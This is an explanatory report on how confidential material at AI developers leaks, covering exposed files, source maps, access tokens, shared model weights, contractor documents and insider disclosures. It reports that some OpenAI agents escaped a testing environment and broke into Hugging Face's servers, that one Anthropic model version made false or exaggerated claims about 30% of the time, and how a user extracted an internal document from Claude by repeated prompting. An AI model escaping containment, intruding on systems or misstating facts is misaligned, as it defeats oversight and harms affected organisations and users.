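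DeepSeek tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but reported in its January 2025 paper on R1 that the approach had failed. It also found that checking the reasoning step by step was not worth the effort. In the simpler method that worked, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Failed attempts therefore push the model away from bad reasoning, whereas STaR discards them. An experimental version, R1-Zero, used this training without any worked examples and went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the exam that OpenAI had used for o1.

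DeepSeek had published this algorithm in a paper on a maths model in February 2024, less than eleven weeks after the first Q* reports, and the work had probably begun before them. The R1 paper credits OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results through longer reasoning, and otherwise builds on published research and DeepSeek's own models. Moonshot described a similar method in the same month as the R1 paper, also without a tree search. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is evidence against a leak of the method, because he had little reason to flatter a competitor.

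The release of o1 helped rivals in ways that the leaks had not. It gave them scores to aim for, charts showing that more training and longer thinking both improved results, and several complete examples of the model's reasoning. A team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied those examples for its *O1 Replication Journey*, a public attempt to copy the model that began in October 2024. In a second paper, the team reported a shortcut that was possible only because o1 had been released: training another model on its solutions. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs in this way.

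The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. DeepSeek previewed R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after the first o1 models came out, and released the full model 130 days after o1. It could have moved this quickly because the Q* or Strawberry reports had persuaded its managers to start early, or because it had already spent the year training models on maths. The February paper is better evidence for the second possibility. But researchers rarely cite a newspaper as the reason for a project, so a leak that affected only a budget decision would not show up in published papers.

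## How are internal documents exposed by accident?

Accidental leaks, unlike the disclosures to reporters about Q* and Strawberry, don't depend on anyone choosing to talk, so even limiting access to a few loyal people only partly prevents them. Within a week in March 2026, Anthropic exposed a draft announcement of its most powerful model and then the source code of one of its most popular products. Microsoft researchers had earlier exposed far more data through a shared link, and in late 2025 a user got Claude to reproduce an internal Anthropic document.

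### Files that were public unless someone marked them private

Anthropic publishes its blog with a content management system, third-party software that stores text, images and documents and turns them into web pages. The system made every upload public unless the uploader changed a setting, even if no page on Anthropic's website linked to the file. Anyone with some technical knowledge could request the files without logging in, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*.

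Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material independently. Fortune asked Pauwels to assess it, and he found nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. The magazine told Anthropic about the files on Thursday 26 March and published its story that evening, after the company had closed the store to the public. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. Nolan did not report how long the files had been open or whether anyone else had copied them.

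Many of the files were unused logos and banners. The most important was a draft blog post about a model called both Claude Mythos and Capybara. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that, according to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model and planned to place it in a new tier above Opus, until then its largest. The model was expensive to run. Anthropic considered it far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, so it planned to offer the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software.

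This was an existence leak. Competitors could learn what Anthropic had built, what it was good at and who would get it first, but Nolan reported nothing about the model's design or training. Anthropic confirmed the main point the same day, calling the model a "step change" and saying early access customers were already testing it. It later shared Mythos with selected partners, as planned in the draft.

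Other files had nothing to do with research. One described a private retreat in the English countryside for the heads of large European companies, and the title of an image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

The public default made a leak likely even if staff were fairly careful. Suppose they upload 500 confidential files over several years and forget to make one in every hundred private. On average they will expose five, and the chance that they expose none is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Nobody inside the company sees anything wrong when this happens. With a private default, the same forgetfulness would have left a few images missing from public pages, so someone would soon have noticed.

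Outsiders are also getting better at finding such files. Nolan pointed out that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's own, can write scripts that search a whole data store and find patterns in file names that a person might miss.

### A debugging file in a public release

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, consists of a language model and a "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools and limits what it may do with them. Customers install the harness on their own computers and reach the model over the internet. On the night of 30 to 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 through npm, a public registry where programmers download and update software. The package mistakenly included a source map.

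A source map links the code that a computer runs to the code that engineers wrote. An engineer might write a function called checkPermission, with a comment explaining why it exists. Before release, a program called a bundler deletes the comments, shortens the names to single letters and packs thousands of files into a few very long lines. The result runs just as well but is hard to read. It is also hard to repair, because an error report might refer only to character 48,210 of line 1. The source map lists which file, line and name each position came from, so a debugging tool can trace the error to checkPermission, on line 212 of a particular file. A source map can also contain the original code or the address of a copy.

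The Claude Code source map pointed to a publicly downloadable copy of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. The copy held about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, had posted a download link on the social network X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, VentureBeat (2026) reported. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that the post had more than 28.8 million views.

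InfoQ traced the mistake to another default. Anthropic built Claude Code with Bun, a tool that InfoQ said produces source maps unless developers turn them off. A one-line rule excluding such files would have kept the map out of the package, as would a trial run that lists the package's contents before publication. ITPro reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated". Both explanations could be true, since the default would explain why the map existed and the manual step would explain why nobody removed it before publication.

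Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). If the denial is right, the normal safeguards were not enough to catch the file. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Apple made a comparable mistake later that year, when it left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store website.

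The leak exposed the methods used in Claude Code's harness. Engineers could read how it gives each of about 40 tools its own permissions, divides work among several copies of the agent and compresses long conversations to fit the model's limits. They also found that Claude Code adds fake tool descriptions to spoil the data of competitors who train models on its output. A competitor that knows about the fakes can try to filter them out. The leak did not expose the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said that it included no sensitive customer data or credentials.

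The code also revealed plans and test results. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported dozens of unreleased features that appeared finished, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that one version of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version.

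Some programmers thought the headlines exaggerated the damage. Anyone who had installed Claude Code already had the packed version of the program, with many of its instructions to the model in plain text, and outsiders had partly reconstructed how it worked. InfoQ countered that the leaked code was much easier to understand because it included the original names, comments and file structure. The programmers' argument is also weaker for the product plans, which Axios considered the main new information.

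### Why Anthropic could not take the code back

Anthropic removed the faulty version from npm, which stopped new downloads but didn't remove the copies people had already made. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a user can copy, or "fork", a whole project (called a repository) in a few seconds. *Inside Claude Code* put the number of forks at more than 40,000 by the time Anthropic acted, and The Hacker News reported 82,000 for one repository in early April.

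Anthropic sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law under which a website removes material after a copyright owner notifies it. Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that the notices temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the original total.

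Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had rewritten the core of Claude Code overnight in another programming language, Python, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The rewrite, called Claw-Code, was still online at the end of April. Copyright covers the way a program is written but not the ideas behind it, and no court had decided whether an AI rewrite of leaked code counts as an independent work. Jenkins thought Claw-Code probably lacked the originality to qualify. But Anthropic's copyright claim was uncertain too, because Claude Code had reportedly written about 90% of its own code, and American copyright law does not protect work produced by AI without a human author.

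A rewrite like this used to take a team of programmers much longer, but one person with a coding agent can now do it in a night, which makes takedown notices less effective. Engineers had also published detailed descriptions of the code, and a takedown notice could not undo what readers had already learned from them.

The Hacker News reported that the security company Zscaler had found a repository advertised as the leaked code that installed data-stealing software on downloaders' computers.

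### A link that stayed open for nearly three years

A company can cancel a leaked link or password, unlike leaked code. In June 2023, Microsoft learned of a much larger exposure and cancelled the link within two days. By then the link had been on GitHub for almost three years.

Researchers in Microsoft's AI division shared image-recognition models by posting a link to files on Azure, the company's cloud service. The link contained a token, a signed piece of text that gives access to anyone who has it. The person creating a token chooses which files it opens, what visitors may do with them and when it expires. This one opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, and let visitors change or delete files as well as read them.

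The security company Wiz found a link that exposed internal Microsoft data while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* lists backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. Wiz also warned that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the AI models stored there, which other researchers would then have downloaded and run.

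Microsoft missed at least two chances to fix the exposure. The researchers posted the token in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051. An expiry date helps only if the person renewing a link checks what it opens. In its account of the incident, Microsoft (2023) recommends that such links last an hour or less. It also admits that its own scanning system had detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm.

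Administrators had little chance of noticing the problem because the storage account looked private when they inspected it. Azure also kept no list of these tokens, since a user's own computer creates them. Cancelling a token meant changing the key that had signed it, which broke every other link signed with that key.

Microsoft said that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported that anyone besides Wiz had used the link, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. Azure keeps detailed records of a token's use only if the account's owner has turned them on, and by default it keeps summary figures for just 93 days. Neither company mentioned unreleased models or training methods among the files, although the 30,000 messages could easily have included some discussion of both.

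InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (November 2026) described how Claude Code users leaked passwords. When a user told the program to stop asking permission for a command, it saved the command, often with a password inside, to a file in the project's folder. Many users then published the whole folder. The security company GitGuardian found 31,088 different passwords and keys in public repositories, of which 5,343 still worked. Deleting the file was not enough because GitHub projects keep their earlier versions, so users had to replace each password, which they could do only if they knew it had leaked.

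### Text that Claude had learned in training

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered a long internal document from Claude Opus 4.5 by asking the model for it. The model could reproduce much of the text because Anthropic had trained it on the document.

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word, unrelated to Microsoft's access tokens). At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next in the training text more likely. Training on a passage once usually changes these probabilities only a little. Training on the same document many times can make the correct next token almost certain at every step, and the model can then reproduce the document from its opening words.

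Very small differences in these probabilities greatly change the chance of reproducing a long text exactly. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens without a mistake (0.99^100) and practically no chance of reproducing 14,000. At 99.99%, the chance for 14,000 tokens is about 25%. Someone trying to extract a text can improve these odds by making the model always choose the most likely token, or by running it several times and keeping the wording the runs have in common.

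Weiss had been trying to extract the model's system message, the instructions that a developer supplies at the start of each conversation. Some answers included a section called "soul_overview", which he first suspected the model had made up. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that he then had the model produce the answer ten more times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. Weiss eventually recovered about 14,000 tokens. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reported that the text described the character, ethics and self-perception that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

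He concluded that the model had learned the text in training. He wrote that it was "too stable to be pure inference" and "too lossy to be runtime injection" (quoted in WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character*, 2025). In other words, an invented text would have changed more between attempts, and a model copying from instructions in its prompt would have made fewer mistakes. The first point is good but not conclusive, because a model that always chooses its most likely token will also repeat an invented text almost word for word.

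Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate examples. Her confirmation did not cover every sentence in Weiss's copy. On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the full document, which it calls Claude's constitution, and gave up nearly all its rights to the text. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at more than 35,000 tokens. Weiss may have recovered only part of the document, or Anthropic may have expanded it before publishing it.

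Rivals could learn from Weiss's copy what Anthropic wanted Claude to value, but little about how to train a model to behave that way. The way the document leaked is more worrying than its contents. Anthropic could restrict the original file to a few employees, but once it had trained a public model on the text, any user could try to extract it. A developer can block some of these requests, but it can remove the text only by changing or withdrawing the model.

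### Emails and drafts sent to the wrong person

Outsiders found all of these leaks in places that anyone could access. Emails sent to the wrong address and drafts forwarded too widely leave much less public evidence, so we can learn little from the published cases about how common those mistakes are at AI companies.

An employee can expose a confidential document by emailing it to the wrong person. For example, an employee might type the first letters of a colleague's name and not notice that the email program has filled in a customer's address, sending the customer an internal safety assessment. If the employee then asks for the file to be deleted, the customer, who has a business relationship to protect, will probably agree. Few people ever learn of the mistake, and they have little reason to tell a reporter. Privacy law may require the company to report it if the document contains personal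 data, but a training recipe usually contains none.

Security researchers have a reason to publicize the open databases they find. Wiz, for example, looks for such exposures as part of its business and gains a reputation by publishing them. Shou's post reached millions of people within days. Publicly known cases therefore overrepresent mistakes that outsiders can search for.

Companies that avoid email can make similar mistakes in other software. At OpenAI, an employee could post a file in a Slack channel with too many members or give an outside partner access to the wrong channel. Forwarding is harder to notice because each step can look reasonable. For example, an author sends a draft to a reviewer, who asks a colleague to check one calculation, and the colleague keeps the whole file. Contractors can make any of these mistakes with documents a developer gave them, and the developer may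 never find out.

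## What happens to material shared with outsiders in confidence?

A developer that gives confidential material to a reviewer, customer or contractor relies on security that it does not run and usually cannot inspect. Meta's LLaMA models leaked this way in 2023, as did a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. One company that supplies AI developers with training data left its clients' working documents open to anyone with the link, and hackers broke into another such company.

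### LLaMA's approved researchers

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, a blog post of 24 February 2023, described the release as public, but anyone who wanted the weights had to apply. Meta judged applications case by case, accepting them from researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups and company laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use. Because Meta had also published a paper on the models and shared code for running them, the restriction protected few training secrets and mainly let Meta control who could use the models.

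That control probably lasted six or seven days from the announcement to the leak. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that someone posted the models on the anonymous forum 4chan on Friday 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gave the same date. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* put the post on Thursday evening. OODA Loop dated the leak to late February, but it wrote its account in June or later, while the other three outlets covered the leak when it was fresh news.

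The 4chan user shared the models as a torrent. People downloading a torrent get pieces of the file from one another, so the models' owner has no central server to shut down. Someone then mocked the application process by proposing to add the torrent link to LLaMA's GitHub page.

Meta sent approved applicants a download link, and the leaker accidentally left theirs in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known online as shawwn, described what followed in an interview with The Verge and posted the transcript. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files he already had and found the link. It still worked and downloaded the models directly from Meta much faster. He told people online, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had copied all the files to another company's servers and changed his download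 script to use them.

Presser took part in the events he described, but other evidence supports his account. The notes that shawwn published with the script at the time match it, and Meta later named his project in a legal notice. The notes also show how easy the models were to copy, since one server downloaded all four sizes (235 gigabytes) in 98 minutes.

Presser thought Meta could find the leaker by checking the link against its list of links sent out. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source, so it is unclear whether it checked. A match would have identified an approved applicant but not necessarily the person who posted the files, since an applicant could have forwarded the link to a colleague. Without the link, Meta would have had much less evidence of who leaked the files. An engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked models with the official ones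 and found that they matched, which suggests that Meta had not altered the files for each recipient.

### How many people had LLaMA?

Meta does not appear to have published the number of researchers it approved. In a letter dated 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta for that number and for the criteria it had used to vet the researchers (US Senate, 2023). VentureBeat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science.

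The number of people who had LLaMA's files in the first week might have been a few dozen or several thousand. The closest public figure is from July 2023, when Meta wrote that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. That figure doesn't show how many requests were approved, and many could have come after the leak made LLaMA famous. As with Google's memo, any leak rate per person would be a guess.

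The missing number matters because one careless or defiant recipient is enough to cause a leak. Suppose a company wants a 90% chance that nobody leaks a file, and each recipient decides independently. With 10 recipients, each can have about a 1 in 95 chance of leaking it, but with 1,000, that chance has to be below 1 in 9,000, which is a lot to expect of people whose only tie to the company is an application form.

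### What Meta did next

In a statement to Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*), Meta did not deny the leak. It admitted that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how it released the models. It began asking websites to remove copies, and on 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about Presser's download script. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 related projects. By then the script had been pointing to his copy for about two weeks, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

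The senators argued that Meta "should have known" the models would spread, because so little protected them. That seems fair. Meta had checked applicants' identities, but this couldn't stop an approved person from uploading the files. Its licence was also weak, because strangers who downloaded the torrent had never agreed to it. Meta could still claim copyright, as it did in the notice to GitHub, but it would have had to find and pursue each copy.

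Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in "the worst place of all". Researchers who followed the rules still had to apply for access, while anyone with bad intentions could download it.

In July 2023 Meta dropped the approach and released the next version, Llama 2, free of charge. The leak may have made this decision easier, because outsiders' improvements to the leaked models, which Luke Sernau described in his memo at Google, had shown Meta what it could gain. But there is no good evidence that the leak caused the decision. Meta already favoured openness, and the senators noted in their letter that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

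### The marked copy from Mistral

The next well-known model to leak this way was one Mistral had built from Llama 2. On about 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted it as miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, VentureBeat reported. The model used Mistral's prompt format, and in most early tests it did at least as well as Mixtral, the company's strongest open model. Some people suspected a publicity stunt because Mistral had released Mixtral as a torrent, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

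Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation in a post on X dated 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had chosen the customer, but probably not which of its employees had access. A developer that gives a file to a company is trusting everyone there who can open it, and may never learn how many people that is.

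Mensch wrote that the leaked copy was "watermarked", or marked in some identifiable way. He did not explain what the mark was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it had led Mistral to the employee. A different mark for each customer would have shown whose copy leaked, while a shared mark could only have proved that the model was Mistral's. Mensch responded within about three days and was quite specific, which fits customer-specific marks, but the employee or the customer could also have confessed.

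The mark did not stop the employee from posting the model or strangers from using it. Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, rounding the model's weights so that it took up less memory (a weight of 0.3172 might become 0.32). Quantised models are easier to run but harder to train further. Before Mensch confirmed the leak, another user had converted the weights back to a more precise format. This can't recover the lost digits (0.32 becomes 0.3200, not 0.3172), but it makes further training practical. Hugging Face hosts a model that someone trained from such a conversion, and the model's page describes its origin as a leak. Nobody has shown publicly whether Mistral's mark survived these changes.

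Mistral made little effort to get the model back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the model's removal. He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old. Mistral had finished the model's main training run by the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, and he wrote that the company had made good progress since. He also admitted that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". Sharing only outdated material limits the damage from a leak, though it doesn't make a leak less likely.

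### Instructions for contractors

Training a model takes a lot of human work, and developers pay outside companies for much of it. These companies recruit people to write example answers, grade a model's replies or record conversations. To do this well, the workers need to know what the developer wants to improve, so their instructions can amount to a list of the model's weaknesses and the planned fixes. A rival could use some of this directly, for instance by giving any grading rules to its own contractors.

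In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies, had left working documents for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link. Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs. Some of the documents were manuals that Google had marked confidential, with descriptions of problems with its chatbot Bard and instructions for contractors on how to fix them. Others covered an xAI project to improve its model's conversation and included a list of 700 prompts.

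This was an accidental leak much like Microsoft's. Scale presumably used open links to avoid adding and removing people from each document as its large group of freelance workers changed. But a worker who leaves the project still has the link, and so does anyone they sent it to. Scale responded by starting an investigation and switching off public sharing. Clients could not tell how many other people had read the documents.

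It is hard to say whether Scale lost any customers because of the exposure, since many were already reconsidering. That month Meta had agreed to buy 49% of the company, which gave Meta's competitors a reason to worry about who could see their plans. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reported OpenAI's departure on 19 June, several days before Business Insider published its findings, so OpenAI was not reacting to that report. There is little public evidence of what Google or xAI did about the documents.

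### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The 2026 incident at Mercor was an intrusion rather than a leak, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to share a file, because each recipient is another place someone can steal it from.

The attack on Mercor began in March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from the computers that ran it. The malicious version was gone within hours of its discovery, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies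 including OpenAI*, reported that a second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. As samples, Lapsus$ published what looked like Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Mercor confirmed the breach but not what the hackers took. Nolan wrote that reports of the hackers obtaining customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web, in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), wrote that the attack had exposed what might be the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The public evidence in early April did not support a claim that strong. Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate because it makes money from extortion, and Mercor had a reason to reveal as little as possible.

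Mercor's clients responded differently:

- Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a spokesman confirmed in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Benzinga, citing Wired, described the pause as indefinite.
- OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether the hackers had reached its private datasets. It said that the breach did not affect its users' data.
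- Anthropic declined to comment, though The Next Web reported that it was investigating too.

To prevent the attack, these clients would have had to know which software libraries Mercor used and notice a malicious update within hours. Choosing more loyal people at Mercor would not have helped. A developer can ask a supplier about its security before signing a contract, but the answers can go out of date and may not cover the supplier's own suppliers.

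Other companies' confidential material may also have reached Mercor's clients. In lawsuits filed after the breach, contractors alleged that Mercor trained its clients' models on material that other companies might own. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims. If this allegation is true, an AI developer could receive another company's secrets from its data supplier without knowing it.

### Sharing a file or sharing access

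Meta could have let researchers study LLaMA without sending them the weights. The senators asked whether it had considered using an API or a "more limited sandbox". Both keep the weights on computers the owner controls, but a sandbox lets researchers run experiments on the model itself instead of only sending it questions. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already offered their newest models only through APIs or consumer products.

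API access lets the owner act after something goes wrong. The owner can record what each account does, limit how much it can use and close it if it is misused. Meta closed the leaker's link within hours of Presser's posts, but by then the files were on other people's computers. Closing an API account at that point would have ended the access.

A sandbox can also limit how much data leaves it. If Meta had let each researcher export 10 megabytes of results a day, one researcher would have needed about 64 years to smuggle out all 235 gigabytes of LLaMA. The smallest model, at roughly 14 gigabytes, would have taken nearly four years, or about one year if first quantised to a quarter of its size. Several researchers working together could have done it sooner, so Meta would still have had to watch for suspicious transfers, but it would have had months to notice them. Presser's script took less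 than two hours.

Supervised access makes some research harder. Meta argued in its announcement that restricted access had limited researchers' understanding of how and why large models work, and the senators conceded that having the full model makes some research and testing easier. A researcher who wants to trace how a model stores a fact needs to look at its weights, which an ordinary API doesn't expose. A well-designed sandbox could allow this, but the owner would have to pay for the computers and staff, and could see what its critics were testing. To get the same benefit with LLaMA, Meta would have had to host experiments for many laboratories.

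Leaks by recipients also make owners less willing to share. Stella Biderman, the director of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would "make it harder for people to release things". Honest researchers could lose access to later models because the leaker gave everyone access to this one.

An owner who keeps a model on its own servers and shares it through an API can protect the weights much better than it can hide the model's existence or anything the model can repeat, such as Anthropic's internal document on Claude's character.

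Some outsiders do seem to keep shared files private. Microsoft, for example, had the weights of OpenAI's unreleased models in 2023, and no leak from it has become public. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and would have lost a great deal by being careless. An academic who leaked LLaMA risked much less, perhaps a lawsuit and losing future access to Meta's models. This comparison is only suggestive, because a secret copy might never be discovered.

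Documents are harder to supervise than models. Scale could have made its manuals harder for strangers to find by giving each worker an account, blocking downloads or removing workers' access when they finished a project. But contractors have to read their instructions, so a worker can still photograph the screen or remember the grading rules, and may be working for a rival developer the following month.

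## Why do insiders disclose confidential material?

Most insiders who leak never explain why. The public doesn't know what motivated the people who told reporters about Q* and Strawberry, or whoever took Luke Sernau's memo out of Google. Among named AI insiders, the most common explanation is safety. Several researchers have said they shared information to make AI less dangerous, and their employer has replied that they broke its rules. Companies and prosecutors have accused other insiders of acting for money or a new job. There is much less evidence that people leak AI secrets out of resentment.

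### Sharing for the sake of safety

OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 and three in 2026, accusing them of leaking or mishandling confidential information. The researchers who responded said they had worked with outside experts in ways that were normal at the company.

In April 2024 The Information named the first two as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It relied on one source with knowledge of the matter and could not find out what either man had allegedly leaked.

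Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in a podcast interview, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The first of two documents he described was a memo in which he argued that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important methods. He showed it to colleagues and some company leaders, then to a couple of board members after a serious security incident. OpenAI's HR department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

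The second document was about preparations for advanced AI, including safety and security measures. Aschenbrenner said he had removed sensitive information before sending the document to some outside researchers. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timeline when it said it wanted to solve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) within four years. A deadline for safety research only hints at when a company expects the technology to arrive, but a rival could have done very little with the more explicit dates.

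Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions, but a spokesperson told The New York Times the next month that his concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without seeing the documents and the company's records. The memo was not a leak, since a board is entitled to know about its company's security. The second document was a leak only if OpenAI did not permit the outside researchers to have it at the time. Izmailov's case is even less clear, because the public doesn't know what he allegedly shared or why.

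The 2026 dispute followed an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. In July the company revealed that a group of them had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang managed a program on the safety team.

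The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says the newspaper's sources told it that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company replied the next day.

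OpenAI firmly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers but gave few details. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

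If OpenAI is right, the letter answers only part of the case against its writers. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons. OpenAI may still have good reasons. Publishing them could expose the same sensitive information again or give the researchers grounds for a lawsuit.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each person:

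- Korbak had to talk to METR for the investigation, which had no precedent. He tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. He later posted that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow how a model reasons. He discussed this work with board members and executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He wrote on X that he had never shared the company's intellectual property.
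- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied being the source of a report in The Information about a new design in OpenAI's Astra model. They mentioned rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo and complained that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

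Much of the dispute is about how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers said the policies were changing during the investigation. Both could be right if the company had clear general rules on confidential information but no settled procedure for working with METR. Aschenbrenner had said that his sharing was normal at the time, so OpenAI's unwritten habits may have been looser than its written policies for years. But people accused of breaking a rule have a reason to call it unclear. Wang's case is different because, by her account, she passed nothing to an outsider. She saw a message in her inbox that was meant for someone else, which makes it an accidental leak inside the company.

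### Money and new jobs

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, let employees profit from a secret without finding a buyer for it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if OpenAI releases a certain model this month, and it costs 20 cents because traders put the chance at about 20%. An employee who knows the release is next week can buy 10,000 contracts for $2,000 and collect $10,000. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets. Money is the obvious motive, but the company did not name the employee or describe the trades, and the public doesn't know how much the employee bet or won.

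An employee's bet based on confidential information can leak a secret even if the employee tells nobody. Large purchases push up the price, and other traders may guess that the buyer knows something. At most, they learn that a secret exists, and the evidence is weak because a confident outsider's purchases would move the price in the same way.

An engineer can also use secrets to start a company or become more valuable to a new employer. The strongest example is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while he was involved with technology companies in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors had to prove his intent, but not that a competitor had used the files.

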